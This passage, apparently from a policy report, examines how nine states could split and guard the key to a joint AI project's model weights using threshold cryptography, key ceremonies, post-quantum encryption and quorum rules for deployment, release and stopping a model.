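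The change took longer than IANA intended. In April 2023, IANA learned that the maker of its Keyper HSMs was leaving the business. IANA had chosen these devices partly because they were the only practical HSMs certified to level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023), they could not transfer a private key to another maker's device. IANA still generated a new key later that month but never used it. A year later it generated the present key on Thales Luna devices, and its policy now accepts HSMs at level 3 of FIPS 140-3.

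A hardware security module that does not allow a key to be exported protects it from thieves but also ties the key's owner to one manufacturer. A state in a joint project could face this problem at any time. With threshold cryptography, it would not have to replace the project key, because the members could use resharing to issue a new share to a different device.

### What the ceremony leaves untested

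The root key ceremony has never had to withstand rival governments. Its officers are individual experts from many countries who do not represent states, and both sites are in the United States. PTI estimates that its rules keep the probability of a colluding group below one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. This calculation assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent, but a government that took control of the operator could direct all the staff at once. At the same 5% rate, the probability that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 1 in 270. A government in control of the operator could also do without the officers by drilling the boxes.

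If someone stole the root key, IANA could replace it and the world's DNS software could stop trusting the old one, but nobody can make a stolen model useless that way.

### What a weights ceremony would add

The members of a joint project would need a ceremony to create their keys by distributed key generation. They could use a script, witnesses and recordings, as IANA does, but each member would also have to guard against equipment, random numbers and software prepared by another member.

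Each state can inspect its own HSM in private. The delegations should jointly inspect any equipment they share, such as the computer that relays messages between the HSMs. They could buy 18 identical computers, choose nine by lot and take those apart. If someone had altered four of the 18, the chance of missing all four would be about 4%, provided the inspectors could recognise an altered machine. If only one was altered, the chance of missing it would be 50%. The relay should therefore carry only encrypted and signed messages, so that an altered computer could interrupt the ceremony but not expose any shares.

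Random numbers need similar care, because a device can produce predictable ones that look random. In 2017 researchers discovered that certified security chips from Infineon generated RSA keys that an attacker could work out from the public keys. Each state contributes its own random number to the project key, so one sound contribution is enough to make the key unpredictable. In FROST signing, however, a state whose HSM generates predictable nonces would expose its share the first time it signed. The HSM should therefore combine its own random numbers with a secret seed from another source, so that the result is unpredictable if either source is sound. A hundred throws of an ordinary die give a seed with more than 256 bits of randomness.

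The software has to be reproducible, so that each state can compile the reviewed source code itself and check that its HSM is running the result. Makers usually keep HSM firmware secret, so a state would have to negotiate access to the source code and would still rely partly on the device to report what it was running. The review must also take place well before the ceremony, because a full threshold protocol is too long to read on the spot. Benaloh and colleagues note that an expert can do so with the simplest key generation protocol, which takes about a dozen lines of Python but requires every trustee to take part in decryption.

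A ceremony for nine states could then proceed in six steps:

1. Each delegation arrives with its own HSM and a computer with no network connection.
2. The delegations compare the hashes of the software they have reviewed and choose the relay computer by lot.
3. Each delegation throws its dice in private and enters the results into its HSM.
4. The HSMs generate the shared key, and the delegations compare printed copies of the public commitments.
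5. Several different groups of six open a test file, and a group of five confirms that it can't.
6. All nine delegations sign a record of the public key and the hashes, then take their HSMs home.

The members could adopt one of IANA's rules for the journey home. If a courier loses track of a device holding a new key, even briefly, IANA treats the key as compromised and never puts it into use. Replacing the key is easy as long as nobody has encrypted a checkpoint under it.

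The members also have to avoid making convenient backups of their keys. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, trustees used a threshold protocol on devices that unlocked with their fingerprints. Benaloh and colleagues report that the organisers also copied the trustees' keys onto thumb drives in case a device failed, and kept the drives with the devices in the election administrator's safe. Anyone who could open that safe could have decrypted the votes without the trustees.

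## How long the cryptography must hold

An intruder who copies an encrypted checkpoint today can't read it, but can keep the copy until somebody breaks the encryption. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a 2 December notice from the US National Security Agency (NSA) warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Changing the encryption later doesn't protect the stolen copy, so every layer of the original encryption has to hold for as long as the weights need to stay secret.

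### The weakest layer

| Layer | What its security depends on | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir shares | Good random numbers | Safe |
| AES-256 encryption of the checkpoint | The cipher having no serious shortcut | Expected to hold |
| Wrapping the data key with threshold ElGamal | Discrete logarithms | Broken |
| Wrapping the data key with RSA | Factoring large numbers | Broken |

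Quantum search would cut the work of finding a 256-bit AES key from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still out of reach. Public-key encryption is much more exposed. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both factoring and discrete logarithms efficiently. Nobody has built a large enough quantum computer, and predictions of when or whether anyone will "vary widely", according to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

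The quorum protects the weights only while the encryption that wraps their data keys remains secure. The project's public key is g raised to the private key, so anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can derive the private key from the public key. Without needing any shares, they can then open every copied checkpoint whose data key the cluster wrapped under that public key.

The messages members send need quantum-resistant encryption as much as the wrapped keys do. During key generation, members send each other the points that make up their shares. When they open a checkpoint, they send their parts encrypted to a machine's public key. An eavesdropper who stored this traffic could later recover the shares or the data key.

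A forged deployment approval is useful only while servers still accept the signing key, so the members can replace that key when a threat becomes serious. But they have to get the encryption right before they write the first checkpoint, because an attacker can copy encrypted weights and decrypt them later.

### How long a model needs to stay secret

The commercial reason to keep weights secret is short-lived. Competitors usually match a leading model within a year or two, and a ten-year-old checkpoint would probably have little market value.

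Dangerous abilities may remain a concern for longer. The danger from an old copy that can find flaws in software declines as developers repair those flaws, but the danger from one that can help design a pathogen remains until better vaccines, detection or other defences exist. An old checkpoint adds to the danger only if people can't get the same ability elsewhere, so keeping it secret achieves little if openly available models can do as much in five years. Secrecy for decades makes sense mainly if governments succeed in restricting such models generally, which is also when states would be most likely to set up a joint project.

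Three other risks justify a long period. The weights can contain memorised training data, possibly including classified material. Someone who studies an old model may find ways to manipulate later ones trained from it. And if the members delete a dangerous model by wiping their key shares, a later break in the wrapping would make any surviving copy usable again.

The time needed to replace the encryption also matters. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed adding this to the number of years the data must stay secret. If the total is longer than the time until somebody breaks the old encryption, some data will be exposed too early. A project that wanted 20 years of secrecy and took two years to switch would need its present encryption to survive for 22. Governments do plan this far ahead, and SMBlog notes that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more.

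### Why lattice keys are hard to share

NIST published its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, which can wrap keys, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures. Both are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both standards hide a secret in a long list of linear equations whose answers each contain a small random error, called noise. School algebra could solve the equations if they had no noise, but cryptographers know of no practical way to solve the noisy ones, even with a quantum computer.

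The noise in lattice schemes complicates decryption when several members share the key. In threshold ElGamal, each member raises part of the ciphertext to the power of its key share, which hides the share. In a lattice scheme, each member multiplies its share by the encrypted data. After enough decryptions, anyone who saw the results could solve for the share, so each member has to add fresh noise to its result.

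Lagrange interpolation then multiplies that noise. In the three-of-five example, members 1, 3 and 5 had the coefficients 29, 22 and 12 modulo 31. Suppose a lattice scheme with this modulus encodes a 0 as 0 and a 1 as 15, and rounds the result to the nearer value. If member 5 adds noise of 1, the total changes by 12, so an encoded 0 becomes 12, which rounds to 15 and decodes as a 1. Designers can choose a much larger modulus, which makes everything longer and departs from the standard, or use a sharing method that avoids large coefficients.

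An ML-DSA signer, like a Schnorr signer, computes z = y + c × s, where s is the secret, c the challenge and y a random mask. ML-DSA has the additional difficulty that z must be small, so y must be small too, and a small mask can leak information about the secret. Suppose y lies between −10 and 10. If z is 12, then c × s must be at least 2. The signer therefore discards any z outside a narrower range, say −8 to 8, and starts again. As long as c × s lies between −2 and 2, every value in that range is equally likely, so the remaining signatures reveal nothing about c × s.

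ML-DSA uses rejection sampling, in which a signer retries until the result passes a check. A single signer needs about four or five attempts on average. This is harder for a group because no member knows whether the total will pass until they have added their contributions together, and publishing a total that fails could leak information about the key.

### Candidates for a quantum-resistant quorum

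Mithril produces ML-DSA signatures using a method that PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* calls "secret sharing with short shares". The secret is a sum of small numbers, and each member receives several of them, so no large coefficients are needed. Each member tests its own contribution, and an attempt succeeds only if all of them pass, so the signers run several attempts at once.

However, the number of pieces grows quickly. A six-of-nine quorum would need 126 pieces, with each member holding 56, the same numbers as for the padlocks. *Threshold Signatures Reloaded* (2025), by Mithril's designers, limits the ML-DSA scheme to six parties, too few for Forethought's nine founders. The scheme is fast within that limit. Members compute each message in a few milliseconds at most, and communication ranges from about 10 to 525 kilobytes depending on the threshold.

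Quorus has the members run the rejection test jointly on secret-shared values, so nobody sees a failed attempt. The 2025 design works for any number of parties and, after some preparation, needs as little as 100 kilobytes of communication per party for each attempt. But it assumes an honest majority, so among nine states it can withstand collusion by four, whereas a six-of-nine quorum should withstand collusion by five.

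TALUS, from a team of two, is a third candidate for ML-DSA. According to NIST's list, the TALUS and Mithril teams reported patents or pending patents that may apply, while the Quorus team reported none. Ordinary ML-DSA software should be able to verify signatures from all three.

Decryption matters more for stored checkpoints, but there are fewer candidate schemes for it. Amber is a lattice scheme for sharing keys that builds on a 2004 method for rejecting altered ciphertexts. In the original method, whoever wraps a key creates a one-time signing key pair, uses the public key as a label in the encryption, and signs the result. The members respond only for that label. To disguise a forbidden checkpoint's wrapped key as a harmless one, an insider would have to sign it again under a new label, and the members' response for that label would not open the original wrapped key.

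Adamas is another lattice scheme. THQC splits the decryption key of HQC, which NIST chose in 2025 as a backup to ML-KEM. HQC uses error-correcting codes, so a discovery about lattices would not necessarily affect it. The full submissions to NIST should include comparable measurements for these schemes.

Those submissions are late. When NIST issued the final text of its Threshold Call in January 2026, it planned to have complete packages by 19 October and a report in about 2027 (Brandão, 2026, *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call*). But the preview talks ran until 13 October, with 24 of the 60 proposals in the third round, and on 20 November NIST's page still listed no confirmed deadline for packages. Brandão also stresses that the call is not a competition to select a standard. States beginning a project in 2027 should not expect a standard threshold scheme to be ready.

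### AI-assisted cryptanalysis in 2026

In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, which makes long-term forecasts less reliable. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks that each cost about $100,000 to develop. One roughly halved the effective key length of HAWK, a proposed lattice signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The HAWK attack doesn't affect ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but it gives a joint project good reason to avoid Kettle, a threshold version of HAWK on NIST's list.

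The other attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling, but the full cipher has ten rounds and AES-256 has 14. The attacker would need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs encrypted under one key, whereas encrypting a 2-terabyte checkpoint with a data key involves only about 2³⁷ blocks. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that symmetric ciphers are deliberately messy and hard to untangle. Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key schemes, because they depend on a handful of tidy mathematical problems that too few people have studied.

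On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for the type of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions with this algorithm. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm has an advantage only on lattices much larger than the standard ones. But CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future, so a project that needs decades of secrecy should not rely on lattices alone.

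Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Since those standards replace only public-key algorithms, the advice to adopt them quickly suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key algorithms rather than in AES.

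Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, went further and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He based this on a list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for, which includes EdDSA, pairings, and all curves except the larger P-384 and P-521. The list would cover FROST with Ed25519, BLS signatures, and threshold ElGamal on the most common curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and 3072-bit RSA. The public statements don't settle the question, but a new project has no good reason to use the smaller curves.

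RSA seems to be in a better position. The NSA still accepts it with keys of at least 3072 bits, and Bellovin, on SMBlog, takes this as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. The best factoring methods can also compute discrete logarithms modulo a large prime, so ElGamal modulo a prime also needs a prime of about 3072 bits. These methods do not work against well-chosen elliptic curves.

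For a joint project, who knows about a weakness matters as much as how serious it is. The companies reported their findings to the US government and restricted access to the details. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that outsiders who know more have agreed to keep silent. The United States is the member that the divided key is mainly meant to restrain. If one member secretly knew how to break the project's algorithm, it could open every stored checkpoint alone, and the other eight could not tell.

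### Protecting checkpoints written now

The members don't have to wait for a threshold version of ML-KEM. The cluster could generate two random secrets for each checkpoint and hash them together to make the data key. It would wrap the first secret with threshold ElGamal on a larger curve, such as P-384, then split the second into nine Shamir shares and encrypt each share with a different member's quantum-resistant key. To open the checkpoint, six members would approve the request, decrypt their shares of the second secret, and send them to the attested machine along with their partial decryptions of the first.

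This is called hybrid wrapping, and a thief has to break both methods to defeat it. With the strongest version of ML-KEM, the nine encrypted shares would add about 14 kilobytes to each checkpoint. The cluster can also store a hash of each share so the machine can identify a false one. However, every checkpoint now has its own set of shares, which makes membership changes more laborious.

The members could also use different algorithms for their shares. If five used ML-KEM and four used Classic McEliece, a code-based scheme that cryptographers have studied in some form since 1978, breaking either one would yield at most five shares. But someone who broke ML-KEM would then need help from only one of the other four members.

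For deployments, each state can sign separately with ordinary ML-DSA, and the project's servers can check for six valid signatures. Six signatures at the highest security level take up about 28 kilobytes. Only hardware that accepts a single signature would need a threshold scheme such as Mithril or Quorus.

Algorithms should be easy to replace. CIRG recommends this, along with hybrids and the highest security level a system can support. Encrypting in two layers helps because the members can rewrap the existing data keys without re-encrypting terabytes of weights. A quorum would approve the change, and an attested machine would unwrap each data key and rewrap it with the new algorithm. The members should test the replacement first. Ryan warned users of lattice schemes that a mistake made while rushing to change keys was a greater risk than the new attack.

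Wrapping a key again protects only copies that nobody has taken yet, so the project should keep few copies and delete checkpoints it no longer needs. It should also store the wrapped keys with the members instead of beside the encrypted files. A thief who took only a file would then have to break AES-256, and a later break in elliptic-curve or lattice cryptography would not help. But the host state's data centre writes both the file and the wrapped key and could secretly keep copies of both, so the members' protection against the host depends on whether the algorithms they chose stay secure.

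## Choosing the size and make-up of the quorum

Forethought chose a six-of-nine quorum, but the same cryptography works with any threshold. A higher threshold makes the weights harder to open improperly but shrinks the blocking group, the n − m + 1 members whose refusal or loss is enough to prevent an opening.

Shamir pointed out in 1979 that if every action needs everyone's consent, each member has a veto that "can paralyze the activities of the group". A threshold below n lets a large enough majority act and still lets a large enough minority block action.

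The table shows this trade-off for nine members. Its last two columns assume that each member is independently unavailable 5% of the time and that a thief has an independent 10% chance of getting each share. Both rates are illustrative.

| Members needed to open (m) | Members enough to block | Chance that too few are available | Chance that a thief gets m shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Under 0.0001% | 61% |
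| 2 | 8 | Under 0.0001% | 23% |
| 3 | 7 | Under 0.0001% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0001% | 0.83% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0033% | 0.089% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.064% | 0.0064% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.84% | 0.0003% |
| 8 | 2 | 7.1% | Under 0.0001% |
| 9 | 1 | 37% | Under 0.0001% |

### Working out the odds

A six-of-nine quorum fails when four or more members are unavailable. The probability that exactly k are unavailable is the number of ways to choose k members from nine, times 0.05^k, times 0.95^(9−k):

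- Four unavailable: 126 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁵ = 0.0609%
- Five unavailable: 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴ = 0.0032%
- Six or more unavailable: 0.0001%

The total is about 0.064%, or between five and six hours a year.

The probability of theft is calculated the same way. A thief gets exactly six shares with probability 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ = 0.0061%, and seven or more with probability 0.0003%. The total is about 0.0064%, or one chance in 15,600.

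With a threshold of five, the members would lack a quorum for only about 17 minutes a year, but theft would be 14 times as likely as with six. Shamir recommended this kind of threshold, where n = 2m − 1, to keep a key both safe and usable. With five of nine, the members can still recover the key after losing any four shares, and a thief who steals only four cannot recover it.

With a threshold of eight, a thief's chance falls to about one in 12 million, but the members would lack a quorum for 26 days a year. For a stored checkpoint, a delay of a few days does little harm while a theft is permanent, which favours a threshold above five. However, a threshold of eight would let any two governments block a release indefinitely, and the loss of two shares could make the weights permanently inaccessible.

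### Shared flaws and blocs

These small probabilities come from multiplying the members' individual risks, which is valid only if the risks are independent. According to *Consensus Beyond Thresholds*, a post on the cryptobern blog by cryptographers at the University of Bern, such "safety by numbers" fails when faults and attacks are coordinated. The post quotes Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, who called the assumption of independent failures "absolutely unrealistic".

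Suppose all nine members store their shares in the same model of HSM, and there is a 0.1% chance that somebody finds a flaw that exposes every share. The probability of theft is then at least 0.1%, about 16 times the probability from independent thefts under a six-of-nine rule. Raising the threshold to eight would make independent thefts nearly 800 times less likely to succeed, but it would not reduce the risk from the shared flaw.

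Using several makers limits the damage from a single flaw. If a flaw exposes three shares, the thief still needs three of the other six and, at the 10% rate, has a 1.6% chance of getting them. If it exposes four, the thief needs two of the other five, and the chance rises to 8.1%.

Governments can also act together. The Five Eyes countries, for instance, share intelligence and might be vulnerable to the same intruder. If a thief has a 10% chance of getting all five of their shares and otherwise gets none of them, the probability of collecting six shares rises from 0.0064% to 3.4%. If the five always refuse together, and do so 5% of the time, the probability that the members lack a quorum rises from 0.064% to 5%.

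Under a five-of-nine rule, the Five Eyes could open the weights by themselves. Six is the lowest threshold at which they need help from one of the other four founders, so those four can block an opening if they act together. This is a better reason for choosing six than the calculations that assume independent risks.

### Members with unequal power

A project can give some members more power by giving them more shares. Shamir's cheque-signing company, for instance, could require three shares and give the president three, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president can then sign alone, while a vice-president needs one other person.

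Allocating key shares in proportion to votes would be a mistake in Forethought's plan. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. If only founders held key shares, the United States would have 78% of them, enough to decrypt the weights alone under a two-thirds threshold.

Exact proportions can also require many shares. If the eight smaller founders have equal stakes, the smallest whole numbers that match the equity are 416 shares for the United States and 15 for each of the others. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) describes a more efficient way to handle such large weights. *Swiper* (2023) instead replaces them with a few shares that roughly preserve the balance of power. For nine members, its formula guarantees that 24 shares in total are enough to keep every group with less than two thirds of the votes below three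 quarters of the shares, so the project could set its threshold at 18. However, some groups with slightly more than two thirds of the votes might also fall short of that threshold.

Assigning weights to members can't express every access structure, which is the full list of groups allowed to use a key. *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) gives the example of a secret that A and B can open together, as can C and D, but no other pair can. With weights, at least one member of each permitted pair must hold half the threshold or more. Those two members could then open the secret together, which the rule forbids.

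In 1987, Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed how to share a secret under any access structure in which adding members to an allowed group never disqualifies it. Roughly, their method splits the secret separately among the members of each allowed group, which produces many pieces. A six-of-nine rule has 84 groups of exactly six, and each member belongs to 56 of them, so each member would hold 56 pieces instead of the one piece required by Shamir's scheme.

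Benaloh and Leichter's method usually needs far fewer. It writes the rule as a formula and divides the secret one step at a time:

- **AND:** Choose two random numbers that add up to the secret, and give one to each side. Neither number reveals anything by itself.
- **OR:** Give each side its own copy of the secret.
- **Threshold:** Split the secret by Shamir's scheme.

Each side can be a single member or another formula, in which case the dealer divides that side's number again.

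The founders can guard against blocs directly by setting a separate threshold for each group. Suppose they require approval from three of the Five Eyes countries and three of the four other states. The dealer splits the key into two numbers that add up to it, then shares one among the Five Eyes and the other among the remaining four, each with a threshold of three. Each state still holds a single share.

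No assignment of voting weights to the countries could enforce this rule. All five Five Eyes countries plus two of the other four must fall short, while three from each side must succeed, so one of the other countries would need more voting weight than two Five Eyes countries. But two Five Eyes countries plus all four others must also fall short, so one of the others would need less voting weight than one Five Eyes country.

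If a thief gets either all of the Five Eyes shares or none of them, this rule lowers the probability of theft from 3.4% to 0.037%. It also makes a release easier to block, because refusals from any two of the four other founders are enough. If each member is absent 5% of the time, independently of the others, the members would lack a quorum 1.5% of the time.

Rules like this are practical to run. Alpos and Cachin (2022) built software in which an administrator writes the access structure as a logical formula. They tested it for verifiable secret sharing and signatures and found it added little or no overhead compared with an ordinary threshold.

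With nine members, the shares would stay manageable even under an extremely awkward rule. Nir (2026) proved in *Resolving the Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing* that any access structure for n members needs at most 2^(⌈n/2⌉−1) + 1 numbers per member, where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n rounded up. For nine members, that is at most 17 numbers each. Nir's scheme divides the members into two sides. One side receives copies of the secret hidden under different combinations of random masks, and the other receives masks. The dealer distributes them so that only an allowed group can remove every mask from a copy.

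The limit for nine members is 17 numbers, or 544 bytes for a 256-bit key. For 40 members it would be more than 500,000 numbers, but simple rules need far fewer.

### Votes and keys in Forethought's plan

Forethought's plan has one rule for making major decisions and another for decrypting the weights. Releasing the weights is a major decision, so it requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States can block a release, because everyone else together has less than half the votes. Decryption requires only six of the nine founders. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States, and any of those 28 could decrypt weights that the United States had lawfully voted to keep closed.

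The effect of the voting rule depends on how much of the equity carries votes, because companies can buy equity but get no votes with it. As long as no more than 78% of the equity carries votes, the United States alone has two thirds of the votes and needs only five other founders to agree. If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough, so they would need either unanimity or support from other members.

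The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the condition about founders, so the United States could make major decisions alone while it had two thirds of the votes. The negotiators would have to decide which rule they meant before anyone could build it into a key.

There is a good argument for keeping the mismatch. If the United States seized the data centres and also had a veto over decryption, it would have a running model while its partners had files they couldn't open. Under the six-of-nine rule, the partners could open their own copies and run them on the half of the project's computing capacity outside the United States.

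The argument against a quorum that six allies could meet without the United States is that the United States has to agree to join. Forethought explains in its introduction to the series that the plan gives other countries influence over a small number of decisions and leaves the United States in charge day to day. American negotiators would soon notice that the six allies could release the model over the US government's objection.

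Intelsat, the plan's template, had voting rules that addressed this problem. The 1971 Intelsat agreement, as published by the United Nations (1981), capped any one governor's vote at 40% of the total and distributed the excess equally among the others. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. On a board of nine, the second option would need six governors, the same number as in Forethought's decryption rule.

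If the nine founders voted under the Intelsat rules and the smaller ones had equal stakes, the United States would have 40% and each of the others 7.5%. A decision would need either the United States plus four others, or six others without it. A divided key can reproduce this rule exactly if the United States holds two shares, every other founder holds one, and the threshold is six.

While the United States has two thirds of the votes, a key that encodes Forethought's own voting rule must require the United States and any five of the other eight. In Benaloh and Leichter's construction, the private key x is the sum of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. For example, if x is 7 and the arithmetic is modulo 31, x₁ and x₂ could be 20 and 18. The United States holds x₁, and the other eight hold shares of x₂ with a threshold of five.

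To decrypt, the United States computes u^(x₁) and five of the others jointly compute u^(x₂). Multiplying the two results gives u^x, the value that unwraps the data key, without anyone assembling x. The scheme needs no dealer, because the United States can choose x₁ itself while the others generate x₂ together. Each side should commit to its public value before either reveals it, as in Pedersen's protocol.

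Weighted shares can enforce the same rule, and they also allow compromises. In each row below, the United States can open the model weights with five other founders, and every other founder has one share. The rows differ in how many founders it takes to open the model weights without the United States.

| US shares | Threshold | Others needed without the US | Others the US needs in order to block | Chance that too few are available |
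|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.064% |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 7 | 2 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 8 of 11 | 8 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 9 of 12 | Impossible | None | 5.0% |

The last row matches the voting rule but defeats most of the purpose of dividing the key. The United States still could not open the weights alone, but it could break the agreement and then keep everyone else from opening them. If it lost or destroyed its share, the other eight could never open a checkpoint encrypted under that key. This arrangement lowers the chance of theft at the 10% rate only from 0.0064% to 0.0043%.

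Giving the United States two shares looks like a reasonable compromise. Seven of its eight partners could still open the weights without it. That many are unlikely to agree in an ordinary dispute, but they plausibly would after a seizure of the data centres. If it insists on a full veto, as it might, its partners should recognise that the key would no longer protect them if the United States defected.

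None of these arrangements includes the non-founding members, who could buy up to 23% of the equity. Tying key shares to their votes would mean issuing new key shares each time the equity changed hands. It is simpler to let them vote on releases and leave the key with the founders.

### Different quorums for different powers

Forethought applies the same voting rule to deploying a model and to releasing its weights. A release should need approval from more members than a deployment, because only a release is irreversible. Stopping a model should need the fewest approvals, since an unnecessary stop wastes some time and money, while a delay in stopping a dangerous model could do much more harm.

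The lower quorum for deployment is hard to build because deployment and release both begin with the members decrypting the data key. If five members can decrypt it to deploy the model, the same five can decrypt it to publish the weights. The decryption threshold therefore has to be high enough for a release.

The members can get around this by using the high quorum once to open the model to a group of attested machines that keep the data key inside. Five members could then sign to move the deployment among approved sites or change its settings within agreed limits. New software for those machines must still require the high quorum, since five members could otherwise approve a program that copies the weights out. This arrangement weakens the protection because it relies on the hardware to stop five members from extracting the weights.

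For nine members with equal shares, the thresholds could be as follows:

| Power | Members needed | Members enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a checkpoint, releasing weights or approving new software | 7 | 3 |
| Routine deployment with approved software at approved sites | 5 | 5 |
| Stopping a model | 2 | 8 |

With a threshold of seven of nine, the Five Eyes would need two of the other four founders to open the weights. The members would lack a quorum for about three days a year, which is tolerable when nothing urgent depends on opening a file. If seven proves too many in the first few years, the members can change the threshold. If the states sign separately, the lower quorums don't require additional split keys.

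Five is a low threshold for deployment, and it would let the Five Eyes approve a deployment without the other four founders. That is acceptable only if the high quorum has already approved the model and its software, and if those four can stop the deployment.

Forethought's plan goes further on stopping a model, giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. It does not specify whether one of them could act alone. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept this, and offers a variant in which each founder owns some of the GPUs and can destroy its own. Pausing a model by signed order does less damage than destroying chips if the decision turns out to be a mistake, so the members can require fewer states to approve a pause.

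Letting one state act alone would still be risky. If each of the nine had a 5% chance each year of ordering a stop for a bad reason, such as leverage in a trade dispute, the chance of at least one such stop in a given year would be 37%. Requiring two states reduces this to 7.1%, and requiring three reduces it to 0.84%. Allies tend to support each other in disputes, so the true figures for two and three would be higher. The members could let any two states order a pause of a few days and require a third to extend it.

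A stop order also has to reach the machines, and a host state that wants the model to keep running can cut the connection. Approvals that expire avoid this problem, but if five of the nine members can renew an approval, it lapses only if five decline to sign. Two members could stop the model by withholding their signatures only if each renewal required eight, and absences alone would then interrupt the model about 7% of the time.

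## When shares are lost or destroyed

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its own election. Its members had voted for a month through Helios, an online system that encrypts each ballot and decrypts only the totals. Decryption needed the private keys of all three trustees, and one trustee had irretrievably lost theirs. The IACR announced the failure on 21 November and began a new vote the same day (IACR, 2025).

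The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. Haber, Benaloh and Halevi (2010) had already raised the concern about insiders in *The Helios e-Voting Demo for the IACR*, an evaluation written for the association. They thought that outsiders were unlikely to put great effort into attacking a low-stakes election, but that officers who controlled the association's server might also be candidates. They planned for every member of the election committee to serve as a trustee. Their report covers ballot stuffing and even an association member marking the voting invitations as spam, but not a trustee losing a key.

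The Helios design was also attractive because it was simple. Each trustee generates a key pair alone, and Helios encrypts the votes with the product of the public keys, so the trustees never have to exchange shares. Benaloh and colleagues point out that this design is even more fragile than a single key, because losing any one of the private keys stops the count. Helios had no m-of-n option, according to *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

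For the new vote, the association adopted a two-of-three rule and promised its trustees a written procedure. The new rule lets any two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. A reader commenting on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) suggested three of five instead, which would withstand two colluding trustees and survive two lost keys.

Benaloh and colleagues describe how three trustees can get a two-of-three rule without any new mathematics. They sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, so any two of them together hold all three keys. This does not work for nine states, because to survive any three losses, each state would have to give copies to the next three, and then three states evenly spaced around the table would hold all nine keys.

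The mistake set the association back a month and caused it some embarrassment. Its previous election had drawn 932 votes, about a quarter of the members, according to IACR (2024). The voters could vote again, but nobody could reproduce a model's lost weights from memory.

### From an absent member to a lost model

Under a six-of-nine rule, an absent member causes at most a delay, because its share still exists. If one share is permanently lost, the remaining eight can still open the weights, but three members can now block an opening instead of four. After three losses, all six remaining members must agree, so each has a veto. A fourth loss makes every checkpoint encrypted under that key permanently unreadable.

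Losses can build up unnoticed over the years. Suppose each state has an independent 1% chance per year of losing its share. The probability that at least four shares are gone is about 0.06% after five years and 6.4% after 20. If the members check every share once a year and replace any that are missing, the probability over 20 years falls to about one in 41,000.

A project that lost its model would have to train another, which would cost billions of dollars if Belfield's forecast for the largest runs is right. The second run should cost less than the first, because the project would still have its data and code and would know which experiments had failed. But training starts from random weights, so the result would be a different model and the project would have to redo its safety tests.

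Nobody can recall a stolen model, so if the model has dangerous abilities, the members should still accept a higher risk of loss than of theft. As a last resort, if the model is still running somewhere, the attested machines that hold its data key could wrap that key under a new project key, on an order signed with the states' separate signing keys. The members would have to build this function into the approved software beforehand and protect it as strictly as a release.

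### Backups and divided shares

The simplest precaution is for each state to keep a second copy of its share at another site. In a university election at UCLouvain in Belgium, the trustees saved their private keys on several USB sticks. But every copy gives a thief another place to look. If a thief has a 10% chance of success at each site, a second site raises the chance of stealing a given share to 19%. The chance of collecting six shares rises from 0.0064% to 0.23%, about 36 times as high.

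A central backup would be more dangerous, because a joint project's secretariat could open the weights alone if it held copies of six states' shares. Benaloh and colleagues observe that when a volunteer trustee loses a key, people tend to blame the organiser and the technology supplier, which gives both a strong incentive to keep copies of all the keys. The secretariat would face the same pressure.

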